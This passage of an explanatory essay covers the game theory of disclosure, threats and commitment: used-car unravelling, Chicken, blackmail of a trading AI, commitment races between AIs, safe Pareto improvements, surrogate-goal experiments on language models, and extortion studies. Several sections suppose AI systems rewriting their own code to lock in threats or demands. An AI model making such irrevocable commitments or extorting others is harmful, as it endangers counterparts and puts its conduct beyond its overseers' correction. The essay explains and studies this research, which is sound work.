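2. The three remaining cars are worth $2,000 on average. The owner of the $3,000 car now shows his report.
3. The last two are worth $1,500 on average, so the owner of the $2,000 car shows his as well.
4. Only the worst car is left without a report, and buyers offer $1,000 for it.

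The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument, now called unravelling, in 1981. Sellers are free to say nothing, but buyers treat silence as bad news, so it ends up hiding nothing. Lenders will likewise assume the worst of a borrower who could open his books but refuses. An agent that could easily prove it was trustworthy, but chose not to, would have trouble persuading anyone that it merely valued its privacy.

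The argument needs several conditions. If proof is expensive, some sellers will do without it. With reports at $600 each, the owner of the $2,000 car would clear only $1,400 by buying one, so he stays silent and gets $1,500, as does the owner of the worst car. If buyers can't be sure that a seller has any proof to show, silence is weaker evidence of a bad car. If half the cars of each value have never been inspected, buyers offer about $2,570 for a car without a report, and owners with reports on the two worst cars can withhold them and pass as owners who have none. Unravelling also stops if sellers can forge reports, or if buyers don't notice that one is missing.

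It also requires everybody to agree on what counts as good news. All buyers prefer a better car, so they know which owners have something to hide. But neither the north road nor the south road is better news, and the merchant would keep quiet whichever she took, so the robbers learn nothing from her silence. The same is true of Bob's password and the morning draw at the airport. An agent can therefore prove that it pays its debts and still refuse to reveal its next move in a contest, without giving anyone reason to think worse of it.

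Where people do agree on what the bad news would be, an agent can protect a secret by always refusing to answer, even when the answer would be good news. The United States Navy had a policy of neither confirming nor denying that any particular ship carried nuclear weapons. If it had issued denials for the ships without them, everyone could have identified the rest. The policy kept the secret but did not satisfy people who needed to know. In 1985 New Zealand, which had decided not to admit nuclear-armed ships, turned away the destroyer USS *Buchanan* because the Americans would not say whether it carried nuclear weapons.

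## Threats, exploitation and races to commit first

When a bank correctly foresees that a borrower will repay, both gain. In other dealings, an agent gains from being predicted only because the predictor foresees what the agent will do and settles for less. An agent can also lose by being predictable, if others foresee that it will give in.

### Chicken and the demand game

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or keep going. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses these payoffs, with the first driver's payoff listed first.

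| | Second driver swerves | Second driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **First driver dares** | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |

If the other driver dares with probability *p*, daring is worth 5 − 14*p* on average and swerving 3 − 2*p*, so swerving is better once *p* exceeds one sixth. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window therefore gets 5, while the other swerves and gets 1. He has the leader's advantage, which leaves the follower worse off. Being known for swerving has the opposite effect, because an opponent who is more than five-sixths sure that a driver will swerve does best to dare, which leaves that driver with 1.

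The demand game shows how a weak player can exploit a strong one. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) take the game from Vladimir Slepnev in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers total 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. A person plays against an AI that can simulate her completely. She doesn't know how the AI works, but she has heard that it is a very powerful predictor, so she writes 9. The AI foresees this, and its best reply is to write 1.

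Better prediction can hurt the AI long before it is perfect. Suppose the AI foresees her number with probability *q* and otherwise writes 5. Writing 5 earns her $5 either way. Writing 9 earns her 9*q* dollars on average, because she gets nothing when the AI writes 5, as the two numbers add up to too much. She switches to 9 once *q* passes five ninths. The AI collects $5 at 50% accuracy, an average of 60 cents at 60%, and only $1 at 100%.

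She could exploit the AI because she knew it would make the best reply to whatever it foresaw. If she knew it would write 5 regardless, she could do no better than to write 5 herself. The AI wouldn't have to refuse high demands every time. If it responded to a demand for 9 by writing 1 55% of the time and 5 otherwise, she would average $4.95 by demanding 9, slightly less than the $5 she would get by asking for 5. This milder rule still leaves some chance of a deal with a player who asks for too much by mistake.

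### Refusing to give in

Soares and Fallenstein apply the same idea to blackmail. In their example, a researcher who can predict AI systems by reading their code has written a virus that would crash the stock market, costing him and a wealthy trading AI at least $150 million each. The virus would lie dormant for a day after its release, and he would lose nothing if the AI paid him $100 million in that time. He will release it only if he is quite sure the AI will pay.

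Once the virus is out, paying costs the AI less than refusing, so an AI that follows causal decision theory would pay. The researcher can foresee this, so he releases the virus. If he foresaw that the AI would refuse, he would not release the virus or demand payment.

Refusing can be better than paying even if the researcher's predictions are imperfect. If he misjudges either kind of AI with probability *e*, an AI that pays loses 100(1 − *e*) million dollars on average and one that refuses loses 150*e* million. Refusing is better as long as he is wrong less than 40% of the time. At a 10% error rate, the average loss is $90 million for paying and $15 million for refusing. But refusal protects an agent only from people who predict its response before deciding whether to threaten it. Against someone who releases the virus regardless of what he expects, refusing costs an extra $50 million each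 time.

In a harder version, the researcher steals the AI's original code, and the AI can then rewrite itself before he decides whether to blackmail it. An AI that follows causal decision theory won't, because rewriting itself can't change the copy he is reading. If it is sure that he will blackmail it anyway, it would even pay up to $49 million to avoid becoming an agent that refuses. An updateless agent treats the researcher's forecast and its own choice as results of the same calculation, so it refuses. The researcher can foresee this from the stolen code.

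### The race to commit

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, asks what happens when everyone sees the advantage of committing first. He considers agents that judge each action only by its expected consequences and ignore how the situation arose. Such agents are "bullies" because they will threaten anyone who might give in, and "cowards" because they give in to credible threats unless they worry enough about their reputations. Each therefore wants to commit before the others do. An agent effectively moves second if it learns of another's commitment before making its own, so knowledge matters more than clock time.

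If two agents commit without knowing what the other has done, their commitments may clash, as when both drivers in a game of chicken throw out their steering wheels at once. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a 2026 plan from the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, and by then both are locked in.

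Agents that only want to resist bullies can end up in the same position. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that resolve to punish bullying but define it by different theories of fair bargaining. For example, Anna's AI and Ben's AI might have 20 hours of computer time to share, of which Ben's can use at most 10. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives each AI 10 hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each AI the same fraction of the most it could get, which is 13 hours 20 minutes for Anna's and 6 hours 40 minutes for Ben's. If each AI adopts the theory that favours it and treats any smaller share as bullying, their demands will exceed the total by 3 hours 20 minutes, and they will fight over that time.

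Deciding whether to commit without looking is itself a game of Chicken. With the payoffs above, an agent should hold back if it thinks the other is more than one in six likely to have already committed. This gives some protection against a race, but if an agent is known for holding back, others have a reason to commit sooner.

Kokotajlo accepts that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He thinks advanced AI systems could be more prone to them because they could bind themselves permanently by altering their own code, and because some would have less to fear from retaliation. He doesn't think a clever agent would necessarily see the danger and choose a better commitment, because the pressure to be first leads it to commit before it has thought things through. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave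 her candy, and who fortunately had no way to bind herself to the threat.

He isn't certain the problem is big. It requires agents that can make irrevocable commitments and prove to one another that they have done so, and Leskelä's survey of commitment among AI systems gave reasons to expect early systems to be bad at this.

### Ways out of the race

A policy of refusing threats works only if both sides agree on what counts as a threat, and Anna's and Ben's AIs did not agree. An updateless agent has a different weakness. It picks the policy that looks best before it has learned anything about the others, and Kokotajlo points out that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, when the agent knows least. If it starts out believing that nearly everyone yields, it may settle on always writing 9 in the demand game, and it will then write 9 even against another agent that made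 the same guess.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that a superintelligence could resist pressure by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. This would help the AI in the demand game, because the person would have no reason to expect it to accommodate her demand for 9. But two agents are most likely to clash when both do this. Within days, the post's author had found a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument and claimed only that a small overlap between two commitments need not end in disaster.

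An agent could also leave its commitments open to new considerations, but it would have to specify which ones. If it will reconsider on hearing that the other driver has no steering wheel, it will swerve for anyone who throws theirs out. Anna's and Ben's AIs could avoid their war without rewarding this tactic if they ignored such news but reconsidered on learning that the other side was using a different, defensible standard of fairness. However, a bully can present any demand as a standard of fairness. If both sides had a period in which they could withdraw their commitments, they could discover a clash in time, but each might wait for the other to withdraw first.

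A commitment can instead include instructions for what to do if it clashes with another. Suppose the two AIs still demand 60% each, but both also commit to taking only what the other's demand leaves if the demands add up to more than 100%. Each then gets 40%, and they waste the remaining 20% but don't fight. Neither can gain by demanding more, because once the demands exceed 100%, each AI's share depends only on what the other demanded. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies programs that "renegotiate" in this general way, replacing a clash with an outcome better for both sides.

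Making a clash less harmful can make it more likely. Suppose a crash in Chicken gave each driver a payoff of −2 instead of −9, with the other payoffs unchanged. In the equilibrium where both drivers randomise, each would dare 40% of the time instead of about 17%. The chance of a crash would rise from about 3% to 16%, and each driver's average payoff would fall from 2.67 to 2.2.

### Safe Pareto improvements

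A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is an agreement that does this no matter how the parties would have behaved without it, so they don't have to agree on who would have won. In Chicken, by contrast, if each driver expects the other to swerve, neither will accept a coin toss to decide who swerves.

In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, the second driver has a third option, Concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second driver 0. He would never choose it on his own, because swerving always gives him more. But before playing, the two drivers can sign a binding agreement that uses it. Each writes "dare" or "swerve" on a slip of paper, they reveal the slips at the same time, and they then act as follows.

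| Slips | What the drivers do | New payoffs | Old payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | Second concedes, first pays him 4 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Only the first dares | Second concedes, first pays him 3 | 5, 3 | 5, 1 |
| Only the second dares | Second concedes, first pays him 5 | 3, 5 | 1, 5 |
| Both dare | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 | −9, −9 |

Every new payoff is halfway between the old one and 5. This halves the differences between payoffs, so a driver should still write "swerve" if he thinks the other is more than one-sixth likely to write "dare". If each driver writes what he would have done on the road, neither can lose by signing.

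That is a substantial assumption, since people may take more risks on paper than when they are actually driving. The method also needs a way to enforce the agreement and enough surplus to cover it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that, in randomly generated games, letting players pay each other made safe improvements larger and considerably more common.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal applies this idea to threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Bob's business relies on an AI agent for some decisions. Alice tells the agent that if Bob doesn't leave the local market, she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking him. Bob could instruct his agent in advance to treat Alice burning $100 as just as bad as her buying the advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money instead,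 with the same chance of success and at the same cost to her. If the agent refuses and she carries out this threat, Bob loses nothing.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them the following year. Unlike a policy of never giving in, a surrogate goal doesn't hurt Alice, so she has no reason to race Bob to commit first. But she has to believe that the agent will respond to both threats alike. If it does, she also has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, so Bob might make the agent slightly less willing to give in to the harmful one.

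To test whether language models could follow such a goal, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive surrogate threat to burn money. The aim was for a model to give in to both equally often. Explaining the goal in the prompt worked poorly. Training the model on examples and splitting the task into three prompts both worked much better. The first of these prompts asks whether the text contains a surrogate threat, the second translates it into an ordinary one, and the third asks for a response without mentioning surrogate goals. Splitting the task also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

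The experiments used models that are now well out of date, including GPT-3.5. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to tell them not to. Bob's plan also depends on the threatener believing in the surrogate goal, which the experiments did not test.

### Disclosing secrets on conditions

Some conflicts happen because one side can't show its strength without exposing a weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example in which two countries dispute a territory. Suppose the territory is worth 1 and a war would lower each country's payoff by 0.1. Country B would win with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Country A can't tell which and thinks the two are equally likely.

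A strong B expects 0.6 from war, so it rejects any smaller share, while a weak B will accept 0.2. If A offers 0.6, it keeps 0.4 for certain. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when B is weak and averages 0.2 from a war when B is strong, for an overall average of 0.5. A therefore makes the low offer, and a strong B fights. If B could prove its strength, they could agree on 0.7 for B and 0.3 for A, which is better for both than fighting.

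B could let in inspectors to prove the good news about itself, but they would also find a weak point in its defences, which A could then attack. This risk prevents the unravelling that reveals the quality of used cars.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each side submit a program that reveals that side's secrets only if the other side's program will reveal its own and keep to agreed terms. B's program would reveal the army and the weak point to A only if A's program was bound not to attack. They prove that such programs can support any feasible outcome, including any efficient one, that gives each side at least what the others could hold it to without knowing more. Like Oesterheld's simulating programs, the programs have a small chance of cooperating unconditionally, which leaves them slightly exploitable.

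DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no present human institution or AI system can do this. A program's code might itself reveal the secret before the other side has agreed to anything. To prevent this, they suggest keeping the secret in a separate module, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out forbidden information. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) also warns that requiring agents to reveal their source code may be impractical.

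### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that a player can also exploit an opponent gradually. Their extortion strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate with a fixed probability for each possible outcome of the previous round. One of them, for the payoffs used in Axelrod's tournaments, starts by defecting, then cooperates 69% of the time after both players cooperated and 54% of the time after only its opponent cooperated. It never cooperates after its opponent defects.

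Over a long game, these odds hold the opponent's gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 to a third of the extortioner's. If the opponent always cooperates, the opponent averages 1.91 points a round and the extortioner averages 3.73, which is more than the 3 each would get from mutual cooperation. An opponent who always defects gets only 1. Like the person in the demand game, the extortioner therefore benefits from opponents who adjust to whatever earns them the most points.

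Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, tested this on 60 students at two German universities. Each played 60 rounds against a computer program, without being told what kind of opponent it was. Some programs used extortion, while others were generous, meaning they encouraged cooperation but were not designed to earn more than the opponent.

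| Program | Its average earnings per round |
|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 19.2 cents |
| Mild extortion | 20.8 cents |
| Mild generosity | 23.5 cents |
| Strong generosity | 23.7 cents |

The extortioners beat their opponents but earned less than the generous programs. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortioners, compared with 68% against generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated. Against strong extortion, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents.

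Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected that the students had needed more time and had resented an opponent they thought was a person. They ran the strong programs again with 256 students, varying the number of rounds and whether the students knew they were playing a computer. When students played 500 rounds and knew this, the extortionate program earned 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26. Students' cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. Extortion did not come out ahead in any of the other three conditions, and generosity won whenever students didn't know they were playing a computer.

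People evidently resist extortion less when they know a machine is behind it. Punishment may shame a human extortioner into changing, but it cannot have that effect on a fixed program. An extortioner may therefore gain by showing others that it will not respond to pressure.

In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people tried to extort one another but succeeded only when extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise, their attempts made cooperation collapse. Power also helps extortioners, as *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* found when some players could replace a partner. Those who used this power to extort averaged 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 cents for those who didn't.

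### The madman theory

Extortion takes many rounds to work, so a leader in a single crisis might instead try to seem unpredictable. Schelling and Daniel Ellsberg, who both studied nuclear strategy early in the Cold War, considered whether seeming mad could make a threat believable when carrying it out would be senseless. Richard Nixon later tried this, and the idea became known as the madman theory. In Chicken, a driver only has to convince the other that there is more than a one-in-six chance he will drive straight.

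*Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus 2019) was the first large statistical test, and it used news reports to measure how mad each leader seemed. The results given here are from McManus's 2020 correction, which fixed an error in the data on military power. Leaders with a strong reputation for madness were more likely to be targeted in a new military dispute, so the reputation did not deter attackers. A slight reputation also raised the risk, but by much less.

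A reputation for madness didn't generally help leaders who started disputes either. Targets were more likely to respond with military action when the leader challenging them seemed very mad. But they were less likely to resist a leader with a slight reputation for madness whose country had less than about 40% of the two sides' combined military power.

The finding on deterrence is the more reliable of the two. It draws on 62,384 observations and holds in nearly every alternative analysis that McManus tried, although Saddam Hussein appears in 12 of the 20 most influential observations. The finding on resistance comes from 759 disputes, and only about 14 of them began with a leader who had a strong reputation for madness. It disappears in some alternative analyses, such as one that averages reputations over five years.

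McManus's explanation is that a leader who seems mad can't credibly promise peace. A later summary of her research, published by the business school CEIBS, says that perceived madness makes threats more believable but gives adversaries less reason to concede. If the other driver may ram you after you swerve, you gain little by swerving. An article on Tufts University's website reports that neither Schelling nor Ellsberg expected the approach to work well for long, and that Nixon won no concessions with it. The article also says McManus's work suggests that the approach helps leaders who seem mad in general less than those who seem mad about one particular issue, since an adversary can at least work out what would satisfy the latter.
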